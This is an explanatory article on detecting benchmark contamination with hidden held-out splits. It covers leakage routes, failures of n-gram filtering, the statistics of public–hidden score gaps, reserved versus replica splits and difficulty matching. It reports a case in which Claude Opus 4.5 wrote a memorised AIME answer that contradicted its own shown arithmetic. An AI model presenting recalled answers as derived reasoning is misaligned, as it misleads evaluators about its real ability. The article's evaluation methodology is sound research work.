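# Hidden held-out splits for detecting benchmark contamination

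## Benchmarks, contamination and the idea of a hidden split

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with answers and a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on web text, so the training data may include the test problems. A hidden held-out split is one way to check for this. The benchmark's maintainers publish some of the problems, hold back others of the same kind, and compare a model's accuracy on the two sets. If the model does much better on the published problems, part of its score on them probably comes from memorization. The comparison is informative only if the two sets are alike, and such sets are hard to make.

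In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method of combining the results into one number. The design is the ability the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. A benchmark's maintainers can hide the content and still publish the design in full.

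GSM8K comes up often in work on contamination. It is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems with worked solutions, published in 2021 by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. In a typical problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to find her daily earnings, which are (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18.

### How test problems reach a model

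Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, it minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

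where the sum runs over all positions t. If the text happens to contain a test problem followed by its solution, the same procedure makes that solution more probable after that problem. Nobody at the company need intend this. Later stages tune the model on smaller collections of questions with good answers, or reward it for correct results, and a test problem can slip into those collections as well.

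The most obvious way for a test set to enter training data is through a copy on the web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) notes that scrapers pick up whole test sets from public repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Excluding the original file from training data does not help much, because people soon copy a new benchmark into other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*.

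Sometimes the problems were public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source software, whose fixes are also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to get three leading models from different companies to reproduce this material. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. While working on another task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the task description did not specify but the hidden tests required. It had evidently learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

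Benchmark problems can also enter training data less visibly, through synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found reworded versions of 12.8 percent of HumanEval, a public programming benchmark, in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that GPT-3.5 had generated. Presumably GPT-3.5 had seen the originals. A developer who trained on CodeAlpaca would have trained on part of the test without using the benchmark itself. Testing can also leak problems. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to send the questions there, and the developer may store them and train on them later.

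Developers can also inflate a public score even when the training data contain no test problems, by training several candidate models, running each on the public test and releasing the best. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the strongest. If 27 candidates were equally able and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best score would still be about two standard errors above their true level. This is selection rather than contamination, which here means that the training data contain benchmark problems, their answers or close copies of them. A hidden split can expose both, because luck on the public problems does not carry over to others.

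### Why searching the training data is not enough

One remedy is to find the test problems in the training data and delete them. The usual tool is n-gram overlap, which flags a document if it shares a run of n consecutive words or tokens with a test problem. OpenAI used n = 13 for GPT-3. Yang and colleagues show that simple rewording can evade such a filter. In their version of the duck problem, the birds "produce" eggs and their owner "consumes" three at her morning meal. The arithmetic is the same, but a search for shared 10-grams finds nothing. Translating a problem into another language also evades the filter, and models that Yang and colleagues trained on such rewordings scored far higher on the original problems. The filter also flags text that contains no test problem. For example, two quite different questions in group theory can share a long run because both end in the same list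 of true-or-false options.

A developer with full access to the data and good reason to clean it is better at removing contamination, but still misses some. Anthropic describes three filters in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanied the model's release. One removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer matches. Another removed documents that shared more than 40 percent of their 20-token runs with a test. The third searched for canary strings, unusual character sequences that some benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Reworded questions from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, still got through, as did official solutions and answers written by other models.

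Commercial developers often do not disclose where their training data come from, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so outsiders often cannot search the data for test problems. Researchers have therefore tried to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to the exact wording of a test problem. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), these signals can be weak in modern models, and small changes in wording can change the result. Comparing a model's scores on public and hidden problems requires only its answers.

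### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination means that benchmark problems appeared in the training data. Memorisation means that the model answers a problem by recalling specifics of it from training, rather than by a method that would also work on unseen problems. A model cannot memorise a benchmark problem without contamination, but contamination does not guarantee that it will.

The Opus 4.5 system card contains a good example of memorisation. An AIME problem asks for m + n, where m/n is the probability, in lowest terms, that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded, and arrived at 27,903/32,768. Those two numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic takes this as a sign of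 memorisation, and it is hard to explain otherwise. Without the mistaken subtraction, though, the model's method would have given 109/128 and so 237.

Contamination alone is weak evidence about a model's ability. A strong model may have read a problem it would have solved anyway, or may have retained almost nothing from a single reading among trillions of tokens. It may also have learned a method from the published solution that it can use on other problems. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a comparison with competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who have worked through thousands of problems, many from earlier contests. Their medals are still respected even though they prepared this way.

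The effect of contamination on benchmark scores varies widely. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on copied test problems, and the entire gain vanished when the wording or the numbers changed. CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about scientific charts, gave a very different result. Anthropic reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs were in the training data. Staff then rewrote 100 items by hand so that the correct answers changed, and the model and two competitors' models all scored higher on the new versions than on the old. Anthropic concludes that memorisation contributed little, which is probably right, but since all three models improved, the rewritten items may be slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorisation.

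*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that has seen 10,000 questions in the style of GSM8K and one that has seen three. The first may well answer the next question by routine rather than by reasoning. As long as the 10,000 do not include the test problems or close copies, this practice is not contamination in the sense used here, and it should help equally on public and hidden problems.

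### Comparing the two scores

A benchmark's public split is the part that model developers can read, and its hidden split is the part whose problems, or at least solutions, the benchmark's maintainers withhold. The public–hidden gap is a model's accuracy on the public split minus its accuracy on the hidden split, in percentage points.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, and its makers publish a random 500 and keep the rest hidden. A model can solve 70 percent of such problems by working them out, and it has also memorised the answers to 200 of the public ones. On the public split, it gets those 200 right plus 70 percent of the other 300, for a total of 410 out of 500, or 82 percent. On the hidden split, where it has memorised no answers, it gets 350, or 70 percent. The gap is only 12 points, even though the model memorised 40 percent of the public problems, because it would have solved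 about 140 of those 200 anyway.

*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) reports a similar case, on a test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. It compares accuracy on the development and test splits, both of which are public. A model called mDeBERTa scored 100 percent on the English development split and 89 percent on the test split; in Swahili the drop was 25 points. According to its documentation, the training data included the development split. A larger model, XLM-R-large, showed almost no gap, with 99.8 percent on one English split and 100 percent on the other. This measure therefore gave no sign of contamination, but the model scored only 52.3 percent in languages that the leaked data did not cover. It had most likely trained on both splits, though its documentation does not settle the point. A comparison like this needs one split that the model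 has certainly not seen, and keeping that split secret is how to ensure this.

### Reserved splits and replica sets

Benchmark makers can get hidden problems in two ways. The first, used in the invented example, is to draw them at random from the original pool when creating the benchmark. This is called a reserved split. The hidden and published problems then differ in difficulty only by chance, and statisticians know how large that difference is likely to be. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Thai law, uses a reserved split with quotas for each field of law. It publishes a validation split, holds back a test split of 500 items, and keeps another 672 in reserve in case the test split leaks. Thirteen models ranked in almost the same order on the published and held-back items. If a later model does far better on the published items, the benchmark's makers will conclude that it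 has seen them.

Most benchmark makers, however, held no questions back. To create a hidden split for such a benchmark, someone has to write a replica set of new problems that resemble the old ones as closely as possible. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call this a retro-holdout and stress that nobody should assume it matches the original. If a model scores lower on the replica, it may have memorized the original, or the new problems may be harder. Haimes and colleagues built a replica of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA's makers had discarded many candidate questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues could not repeat the selection and had to limit their work to the questions that had not gone through it.

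### Degrees of hiding

The weakest form of hiding withholds only the answers. Developers can still read the questions, so with some effort they can have people or a strong model solve them and then train on the results. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest hiding the questions instead, though this is so far only a proposal. They would publish the answers and release each question only as the intermediate numbers that a model computes while reading it. A model could generate a reply from those numbers, but developers could not use them to train on the question.

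Other benchmark maintainers withhold the questions too. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, with a few sample items for illustration. Most of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is also unpublished. This protects the problems only until a commercial model is first tested, because testing sends them to the developer's servers. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards under the name SEAL, tries to limit the damage by barring models that may already have been exposed to the prompts.

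Under the strictest arrangement, developers submit their models, and the keeper of the hidden problems runs everything on its own machines. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, launched a service of this kind in July 2026, with three tests and results from a single model. It undertakes to protect both models and data as controlled unclassified information. Handing over a model is a lot to ask of a company whose main asset is that model, so the requirement may keep out the models that people most want to test.

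Hiding a benchmark also prevents outsiders from finding and correcting its errors. When OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. If the benchmark had been fully hidden, only its keeper could have found these faults. Keepers may also have conflicts of interest. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. NIST guidance suggests that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks, so that others can look for faults, and hold back the rest as a test set.

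## What a gap between public and hidden scores can show

A model that has seen neither split of a benchmark will still score somewhat differently on the two, because they contain different problems. Before treating a gap between public and hidden scores as a sign of memorisation, evaluators need to know how large a gap could arise without it.

### Three parts of a score difference

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks and divided the change in a model's score into three parts. They worked with error rates. In terms of accuracy, the same identity is

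A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

Here S is the public set and S′ the hidden one. D is the pool of all problems that the people who made S, following the same procedure, might have put in the benchmark, and D′ is the corresponding pool for S′. A tester can observe the model's accuracy on each set, A(S) and A(S′), but nobody can observe A(D) or A(D′), the accuracies it would have over the whole pools.

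The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much better the model does on the public problems than on the pool they were drawn from. Training on the public problems widens it, and so does choosing among models by their public scores. Even without either, it is rarely zero, because the public problems are only a sample. The second bracket is the distribution gap, the difference in difficulty between the two pools for this model. The third is sampling error in the hidden set, which may happen to be a little harder or easier than its pool. The model has had no contact with the hidden problems, so ordinary statistics gives the likely size of this error. For the 10,000 new images in one of the two replicas, it was at most about one point either way at 95 percent confidence.

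Suppose a model scores 84 percent on the public set and 76 percent on the hidden one, and both sets are so large that sampling error is negligible. The 8-point gap then combines the effect of memorisation with any difference in difficulty. Memorisation might have added 8 points if the sets are equally hard, or nothing if the hidden set is 8 points harder. It could even have added 12 points if the hidden set is 4 points easier. The two scores are not enough to distinguish these cases, and adding more problems would not help, because that reduces only the sampling error.

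Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. If years of tuning on the public images had inflated the scores, later models' scores should have dropped more on the new images than earlier models' did. They dropped less, which suggests that the drop occurred because the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. To rule that out, they would have needed a test set from exactly the same pool, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

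### Random reservation and replication

A reserved split is such a test set. Its problems are drawn at random from the same pool as the public ones, so D and D′ are the same and the distribution gap is zero. Apart from chance differences, random selection balances every property of the problems, including those nobody thought to measure.

The split has to be random. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 contests on Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on a public part of the test data and a private part decides the winner. Most of the splits were random, and public and private scores usually agreed closely. A contest on detecting surfaces with a robot was an exception, and its organisers confirmed that the two parts were not equivalent samples. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that the training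 and test splits of existing benchmarks may also look like random halves but differ in difficulty, style or construction.

The makers of a replica set have to argue that its distribution is close to the original's. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires that someone who sees only the text of a problem do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Randomly reserving problems meets this standard exactly, while a replica meets it only approximately, and only if its makers matched everything that matters. Braun therefore asks benchmark makers to "publish a matched twin at release". They would reserve a random fraction of the problems while building the benchmark, then release these separately or share them on request with people who agree not to pass them on. Sharing on request seems safer, since scrapers will eventually find a twin that anyone can download. Either way,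 reserving problems at the start takes far less work than writing a comparable set years later and defending the match.

Passing statistical tests supports the claim that a replica matches the original benchmark, but doesn't prove it. Haimes and colleagues required their replica of TruthfulQA to pass four such tests. One compared how three models whose training predated TruthfulQA scored on the original and the replica, and found no significant difference. But for two of the models the margin of error was 7 to 8 points, so the replica could have been several points harder and still passed. This possible difference casts little doubt on the largest inflation they report, 16 points, but considerable doubt on the smaller ones.

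### How many problems it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n independent problems correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy over the whole pool. The public and hidden splits contain different problems, so their errors are independent, and the standard error of the gap is

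SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap.

Say a tester wants to detect a true gap of 5 points in a model that scores about 80 percent. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gaps scatter around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this threshold only half the time. For it to pass 80 percent of the time (a power of 80 percent), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Five points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

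n = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

problems in each set. Other sizes, again at about 80 percent accuracy, work out as follows.

| Problems in each set | 95 percent margin on the gap (points) | Smallest gap detectable with 80 percent power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11.1 | 15.8 |
| 200 | ±7.8 | 11.2 |
| 500 | ±5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | ±1.6 | 2.2 |

A large public split cannot make up for a small hidden one. With 200 hidden problems and 5,000 public ones, the smallest detectable gap is 8.1 points, and even an unlimited number of public problems would lower it only to 7.9.

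A five-point gap between public and hidden scores takes a lot of memorisation to produce, because a model gains only on problems it would otherwise have missed. A model that solves 80 percent of the problems unaided would have to memorise a quarter of the public split to gain five points, and one that solves 90 percent would have to memorise half of it.

When hidden problems are scarce, testers can put each one to the model several times and average the results. This reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of problems. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the problems is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, collecting four answers per problem halves the variance, as doubling the number of problems would, but no amount of repetition can remove more than two thirds of the variance.

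### Correcting with a reference model

A tester can estimate the distribution gap of a replica set with a reference model that cannot have seen the public problems. If the reference model also scores higher on the public set than on the replica, the cause must be difficulty or chance. Subtracting the reference model's gap from the suspect model's gap leaves an excess that memorisation might explain.

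In a hypothetical example, two models are tested on a public set and a replica, each with 500 problems. The suspect model scores 84 percent on the public set and 76 percent on the replica, a gap of 8 ± 4.9 points, which is statistically significant on its own. The reference model scores 71 and 69 percent, a gap of 2 ± 5.7 points. The suspect's gap is therefore 6 points larger. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is √(4.9² + 5.7²), or about 7.5 points, so the interval runs from −1.5 to 13.5 and includes zero. Subtracting the reference model's gap lowers the estimate by only 2 points but makes the margin of error about 50 percent larger.

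In fact the errors are not independent, because both models answered the same problems. If the replica happens to contain unusually many hard problems, both models lose points on it, and the subtraction cancels much of that bad luck. To make use of this, the tester takes the suspect's mark on each problem minus the reference model's (1, 0 or −1), averages these differences within each set, and subtracts the replica's average from the public one. Miller gives the variance of such a difference as

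Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b),

where a and b are the two models' marks on the same problem. The more the models agree on which problems are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error.

If the two models' marks have the same correlation in both sets, the 6-point excess in the example is significant when that correlation is above about 0.37. At 0.5 the interval shrinks to ±5.4, and at 0.3 it is ±6.3. The four scores alone are not enough to determine significance, because they do not show how far the models' mistakes overlap. A tester also needs the results for each problem, and for a hidden split usually only its keeper has them. Using a typical correlation from two clean models is risky. Memorisation lowers the correlation on the public set, because the suspect model gets hard problems right that the reference model misses, so the clean models' figure would make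 the interval too narrow.

A single reference model measures the difference in difficulty at only one level of ability. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use 20, running each on the public benchmark and a comparison set. They then fit a smooth curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its comparison-set score. In their illustration, a suspect model scores 72 percent on the benchmark and 60 percent on the comparison set. The raw gap is 12 points, but the curve predicts a benchmark score of only 37 percent, so the excess is 35 points. To estimate the margin of error, they repeat the calculation on many random resamples of both the problems and the reference models, since a different choice of models would have produced a different curve.

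If the reference models have seen the benchmark too, the expected score is too high and the excess looks smaller than it is. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this because it makes false accusations less likely, but it also makes real memorisation harder to find. Clean reference models may also be getting scarce. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models (pretrained but not tuned further) can reproduce complete test questions with their answers. A model trained before the benchmark came out avoids this problem, but it is usually much weaker than the suspected model, and its developer may have withdrawn it.

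### Scores near 0 or 100 percent

A weak reference model can fail to reveal a real difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues give the example of an elementary-school pupil who takes two mathematics tests. One covers every grade through the end of high school, and the other covers the grades through eighth and then university mathematics. The pupil will do about equally well on both, because they can't solve high-school or university problems, but a good high-school student would find the second test much harder. A reference model that scores close to 0 percent on both sets gives no information about their relative difficulty.

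Contamination is hard to detect in a model that would score near 100 percent without it, because memorised answers can raise the public score only slightly. If a model solves 95 percent of the problems unaided and has memorised a quarter of the public split, its public score rises by only 1.25 points. Detecting that difference would take more than 4,000 problems in each set.

Differences in difficulty also shrink towards both ends of the scale. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this, in which every problem has a difficulty, every AI model has a skill, and the chance of success depends on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model of skill s has an accuracy of

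Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set is harder on average than another but has the same spread, every model's score drops by the same amount on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the probit scale. In percentage points the drops differ. The same increase in difficulty takes one model from 50 to 38 percent, another from 80 to 71, and a third from 95 to 91. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than the true explanation, but a straight line did fit their models' scores better on the probit scale than in percentage points.

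Subtracting percentage points can give the excess the wrong sign. Suppose a reference model scores 60 percent on the public set and 50 percent on the replica, while the suspect scores 97 and 90 percent. The suspect's gap is 3 points smaller than the reference model's, so its excess appears to be negative. On the probit scale, the same difference in difficulty would raise a score of 90 percent only to 93.8 percent, so the suspect scored about 3 points higher on the public set than expected. In the earlier example, the two models are closer in ability, and the choice of scale changes the excess only from 6 to 6.2 points.

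### Related problems and many models

The sampling formulas treat every problem as a separate draw from the pool. But many benchmarks contain groups of related problems, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated standard errors that allow for this. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the true standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. If the 500 problems in each of the invented sets came in 100 groups of five, and in the worst case a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the margin on the suspect's 8-point gap would be ±11 instead of ±4.9.

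Benchmark makers should also reserve whole groups of related questions when they draw a hidden split. If some questions about a passage are public and others are hidden, a model that trained on the public ones has also trained on the passage.

Published margins of error are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a reported margin of ±4.9 points should be roughly ±8 to ±12.

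Testing many models at once makes false alarms more likely. Someone who checks 20 clean models at the 5 percent level, with independent errors, has a 64 percent chance of flagging at least one. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of constructive mathematical proofs, tests 12 models on original and reworded problems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points higher on the originals. That is significant for a single test, but not after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With this correction for 20 models, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,900 problems in each set instead of 1,000.

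Testing 20 models on the same split does not provide 20 independent pieces of evidence. For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 1,000 tasks that require software tools into a public and a private half. Only one of 20 models did better on the private half, by 0.8 points, and the largest gap in the other direction was 9.6 points. All the models shared one split, so almost all of them would do better on the public half if it happened to get the easier tasks. Chance could hardly explain the pattern if each model had had its own random split. For a model that passes 70 percent of the tasks, luck in the split can easily produce a gap of up to 5.7 points, and the average gaps for Google's and Anthropic's models were about 5. OpenAI's average of 8.4 is harder to explain by luck alone. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to look more closely and not as evidence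 of contamination, which seems right.

The public split can also be harder than the hidden one by chance, which lowers public scores across models. In a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, the 50 leading entries generally did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part. *The Ladder* (2015) attributes this to the 3,600 public examples happening to include a larger share of hard ones. Comparing each model's gap with the average gap across models would remove the effect of such luck, but it would also hide any memorisation that the models have in common.

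### What a gap near zero leaves open

A small measured gap is evidence against memorisation only if the test was precise enough to detect a larger one. A measured gap of 1 ± 5 points is compatible with a true gap of 6, which a model that solves 80 percent of the problems unaided could reach by memorising 30 percent of the public split. To claim that memorisation adds less than 2 points, an evaluator has to show that the whole interval lies below 2. At 80 percent accuracy, that takes about 3,100 problems in each set, even if the measured gap is exactly zero.

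*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, has stronger evidence than most about whether its public scores are inflated. It estimated the ability of 47 model configurations twice, once from the public tasks and once from the private ones. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and for 95 percent of the configurations they differed by at most about one standard error. Large inflation of individual scores is therefore unlikely, though this comparison would not detect a gain well below the standard error.

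Contamination can also raise both scores, as probably happened with XLM-R-large, which was nearly perfect on both splits in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*. If the hidden set is a replica, a difference in difficulty can hide the effect of memorisation. For example, if the replica is 5 points easier than the original and memorisation adds 5 points to the public score, the gap is zero. There will also be no gap if the training data included the public problems but training on them didn't improve the model's score, although the data are contaminated.

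### What a positive gap does not prove

If a model's public score exceeds its score on a reserved split by much more than chance would explain, the public score overstates the model's ability on problems of this kind. Such a gap does not prove contamination, though *NitiBench+* would treat it as proof. Across the 13 models in that paper, the two scores never differed by more than 0.16 points on the benchmark's scale, so chance would be a poor explanation for a large gap. But a developer who never trained on the questions could still have caused one by using the public score to choose among many versions of the model.

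With 500 public problems, such selection would inflate the best score among 27 equally able candidates by nearly 4 points, if each had 80 percent accuracy and their errors were independent. The effect is much smaller with larger sets. The Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues examined drew up to 35,000 entries, and contestants could see each entry's public score, yet any inflation among the top entries was typically below one point. A gap of 8 points on a large reserved split is therefore hard to explain by selection alone. On very large sets, however, even trivial gaps can be statistically significant. In one of these contests, which had about 60,000 public and 139,000 private examples, a gap of half a point was significant.

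A score gap on a replica set has more possible explanations. Some models do better on GSM8K than on its replica, GSM1k, and Braun points out that memorisation is only one possible reason. GSM1k may be harder in some respect that its makers did not match, or the models may have adapted to the style of GSM8K's problems without storing any of their answers, which would be a weakness but not memorisation.

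## Matching domain, difficulty and proof technique

When the hidden problems are not drawn at random, someone has to show that they resemble the public ones. For mathematics problems, the three properties that matter most are domain (the field a problem belongs to), difficulty, and proof technique (the main idea or method used in a solution). Two sets can match in domain and difficulty but still produce a misleading score gap because they require different techniques.

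### Domain

Most benchmark makers label each problem with a field such as algebra or geometry. They can balance these labels by stratified sampling, dividing the pool into groups and drawing the required number of problems from each. *PUTNAMBENCH* (Tsoukalas, Lee et al., 2024) contains 640 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and labels 253 as algebra but only 26 as combinatorics. A hidden split made from a random half of the benchmark would contain 13 combinatorics problems on average, but anything from 8 to 18 would be unremarkable. A stratified draw puts exactly 13 in each half. Some problems have more than one label, bringing the total to 776, so whoever makes the split first has to choose a main label for each problem.

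Strata can combine several properties. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark of single steps from mathematical proofs, sorts its steps by seven topics and four lengths and draws ten from each of the 28 combinations. Drawing equal numbers provides enough examples of rare kinds of problem to study, but it changes the overall mix. A hidden split should have the same mix as the public one, so its makers should take the same fraction of every stratum.

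In a large random split, stratifying improves precision only a little. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the problems on half of a benchmark's topics and 50 percent on the other half. Fixing the mix of topics reduces the standard error of its score by 10 percent, because most of the variation is between problems on the same topic. Matching the mix matters much more for a replica set, where the mix depends on the writers' habits rather than on chance. If two sets differ in mix, evaluators can still calculate accuracy for each domain and average the results using the same weights for both sets.

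Matching splits by label works only if the labels capture what makes problems alike, and labels such as "number theory" are too broad for that. Finding the last two digits of 7²⁰²⁶ and proving that an equation has no solution in whole numbers are both number theory, but the first is a routine calculation, while the second may require an original idea. *ComBench* (2026) has 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, some of which mainly require a rigorous argument, while others also require the solver to construct an object. Kimi-K2.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the first kind and better on the second. If a public split contained mostly arguments and a hidden split mostly constructions, GPT-5.5 would look contaminated next to Kimi-K2.6, even though both splits consisted entirely of combinatorics.

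There is also evidence that topic is the wrong way to group problems for language models. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) had eight small open models solve 3,800 problems. It recorded how active each part of the network was during a solution and how much that part mattered to the text produced, then used an algorithm to group solutions with similar records. The two collections of competition-style problems produced 86 groups, and only one group had more than 70 percent of its problems on the same topic. Across all five collections, one topic dominated 37 percent of the groups based on internal records, compared with 82 percent when the same algorithm grouped solutions by their wording. Two sets with equal shares of algebra and geometry may therefore make quite different demands on a model.

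### Measures of difficulty

The easiest way to measure difficulty is to ask the author or another experienced solver for a rating. Competition organisers make similar judgements when they order problems, and each session of the Putnam runs roughly from easiest to hardest. But these judgements are about how hard the problems are for people. *RIDE* (2025) compares human difficulty ratings of 2,000 competition questions with the results of 35 language models. The rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Two sets with the same average human rating can therefore easily differ in difficulty for models.

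Models can also supply the difficulty ratings. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tests ten models on questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, whose difficulty is known from candidates' answers. The models' ratings were useful for ordering the questions by difficulty, but the overall level and spread of the ratings were systematically wrong. These errors would cancel in a comparison of the two splits if a model misjudged both by the same amount, but a model that has already seen the public problems with their solutions may underrate their difficulty.

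Counting the steps in a written solution is a more objective way to measure difficulty. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), for example, balances proof length between its training and test data. Length is a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-4 solved only one PutnamBench problem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The problem was to show that for all whole numbers a and b of at least 2, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The proof is to take x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 and multiply out. But length can mislead, because a proof that short can depend on a choice that hardly anyone would think of, and a long one can be twenty steps of routine algebra.

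Some benchmark makers choose long proofs for testing. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) took its 771 validation problems from a textbook and from the theorems with the longest proofs in Mizar, an older library of formal mathematics. No Lean versions of these proofs were online for a model to copy. This suits a hard test, but a drop in performance from training to validation problems would partly reflect the longer proofs.

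Human solve rates and times show how hard people find the problems, and the GSM1k paper compared solve rates on its replica and on the original, GSM8K. But results depend on who the solvers are, and times are awkward to record when some people give up. Solvers may also have seen the public problems before. Anyone good enough to attempt old competition problems has probably practised on some of them, and will solve those faster than new ones of equal difficulty.

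For comparing models, the most relevant measure of difficulty is how well uncontaminated models score. Their scores can reveal differences that the problem writers would not expect. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared original benchmark questions with rewordings meant to test the same skill. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the originals. The wrong continuations had been written to mislead, and rewording them made the questions harder for every model. Without the uncontaminated models' scores, the gap would have looked like severe contamination.

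Choosing problems by reference-model scores introduces its own error. Suppose clean models solve 70 percent of the public problems but 50 percent of a batch of new candidates, and the benchmark's makers keep the candidates on which the models scored about 70 percent. Some of these are that easy, and on others the models were lucky. If real differences between candidates account for 80 percent of the variance in their scores, the chosen ones will average about 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 percent when tested again. The hidden split is 4 points harder than it appeared, and an uncontaminated model will show a gap of about that size. To avoid this, the makers should discard the scores they used for selection and test the chosen problems again, preferably with different clean models.

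### Item response theory and anchor questions

A raw solve rate depends on who took the test. A problem that half of a group of weak models can solve is easier than one that half of a group of strong models can solve. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore estimates the difficulty of problems in 25 benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats ability and difficulty as separate quantities. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a given problem is

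P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the problem's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it. The discrimination a measures how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, its chance of success is 73 percent when a = 1 and 88 percent when a = 2. Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by searching for the values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers.

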